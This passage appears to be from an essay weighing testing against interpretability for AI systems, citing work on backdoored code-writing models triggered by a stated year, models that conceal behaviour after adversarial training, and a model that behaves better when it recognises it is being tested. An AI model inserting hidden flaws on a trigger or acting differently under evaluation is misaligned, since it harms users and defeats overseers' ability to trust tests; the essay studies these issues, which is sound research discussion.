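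Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can deal with most of these problems without an explanation of each output. If the developers publish what data they used, a doctor can check whether it included patients of the same age and ethnicity as her own patient, much as she would with a drug trial. They add that a wrong answer can come with an explanation that seems sensible.

Their reply works when someone knows which differences matter. Doctors have learned to ask about age and ethnicity, but nobody has a comparable list for a robot's camera images. A tester who had never heard of LIBERO-PRO might not think of moving the basket five centimetres. Experiments that change one thing at a time can help build such a list. Their results are a kind of explanation, because they predict what the robot will do in scenes nobody has tried. So a thorough test programme gives the owner part of the explanation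 that London says she doesn't need.

A sufficiently capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case more tests of the same kind will not reveal how it behaves in use.

Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors owe patients an explanation of their decisions, and that a doctor who defers to an opaque system can't give one, even if the system is perfectly reliable. Chan would therefore limit such systems to patients in desperate situations or cases where the doctor can confirm the result independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. Chan also argues that London's comparison with lithium is misleading, because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient, even though she doesn't know how it works in the brain. These are good reasons to want explanations in a clinic, but they have less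 force for a robot that stacks boxes, because nobody is owed the reasons for its choice of box unless something goes wrong.

### What looking inside can add

A test covers only the conditions tested, so the case for requiring an internal explanation depends partly on whether the explanation would cover other conditions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed mechanistic interpretability, mostly of language models, in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to find out whether it makes AI safer. They think researchers need it, in principle, to uncover aims that a model's outputs hide, to verify that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and to give guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs.

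One of their examples shows how internal evidence can reveal a problem that tests miss. In 2024 researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the models to conceal it better. A tester who only used prompts giving the year as 2023 could have run a million tests without triggering it. But in a follow-up study, some of the same researchers found that a linear probe on the models' activations could detect the trigger. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time.

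This is strong evidence that activations can reveal something ordinary tests miss. It's weaker evidence that researchers could find a problem nobody had planted, since here they knew the behaviour existed. The probe detected the behaviour but didn't remove it.

Finding nothing is much harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. Suppose the team had put the chance of such a mechanism at 10%, thought it equally likely to be anywhere, and could always recognise it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is still there:

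$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 7.2\%$$

So a flawless search of almost a third of the network would have reduced the team's concern only from 10% to about 7%. Real teams can't measure their coverage this precisely, and a deception mechanism could be spread across many parts of the network. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report what they searched and to say "we found no deception circuit in these parts", which is a much weaker claim than that none exists.

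Careful explanations can also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023 researchers proposed an account of how small networks learn group operations, such as adding hours on a clock. Another team argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. These networks were tiny compared with a VLA. For a language model with nine billion weights, training one common tool for tracing its computations can already take thousands of GPU hours.

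Tools that work on a network's internals can also perform poorly in new conditions. A steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour, often works less well on tasks that differ slightly from the ones used to find it, and there is no error message when it stops working. An owner who relied on one would need to test it in her own factory, as she would test the robot.

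Barez and colleagues conclude that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is "largely untested", although many researchers assume it. They think developers should generally be free to deploy systems that aren't completely transparent if they meet strict practical thresholds, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses. They don't specify how much explanation would be enough for those uses, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

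### Google DeepMind's change of course

Some researchers have responded by keeping the tools of interpretability and giving up on complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which can be tried on today's models and stand in for the real goal. For example, a team that wants to detect hidden aims in future models could practise on a current model in which someone else has planted one.

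The team gives two main reasons. It was disappointed by how little progress ambitious work had made, including its own, and it found that most existing methods struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, such as long chains of reasoning and tool use. Newer models also do more of the things that safety researchers worry about, so there is more to study directly.

The team's main evidence is its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it spent much of 2024 studying. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what a particular score meant for how useful an SAE would be. It learned much more by trying SAEs on specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out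 to be false. SAEs were useful for suggesting things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to study.

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

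The clean record had been misleading, which is a good argument for looking inside a model. But changing a network's activations can disrupt the network in other ways, so some of the bad behaviour behind the 8% figure might be a side effect. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling this out is a central difficulty in such work. The correction was also only partial, so the rate without any awareness of the test could be higher than 8%.

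### Whether the metric takes over

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that this approach again makes explanation a means of improving a score. Interpretability work can be judged by what researchers learn about a model or by how much they improve some measure of its behaviour. According to yogesh, researchers who try to use both standards will end up using only the second, because its results are easier to read. Work on a network's internals must then compete with methods that take less effort, such as rewording the prompt. The projects that survive will be those that outperform these simple methods, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

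yogesh's main example is the natural language autoencoder, a tool that Anthropic presented in May 2026 for translating activations into sentences. Anthropic warns that it can describe things the activations don't contain, and that nobody can trace a sentence back to the part of the activation that produced it. A monitor that used the tool might report that a model was thinking about a test when it wasn't. He therefore doubts that the tool will help with either understanding or safety in the long run.

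Google DeepMind's post already gives a partial reply, that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to discover it. Researchers can also use their account of a model to predict which small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving people, then try it. The team accepts that people can optimise a proxy too hard. For example, a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss real deception.

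I̶n̶ practice, the two sides seem to want different kinds of explanation.
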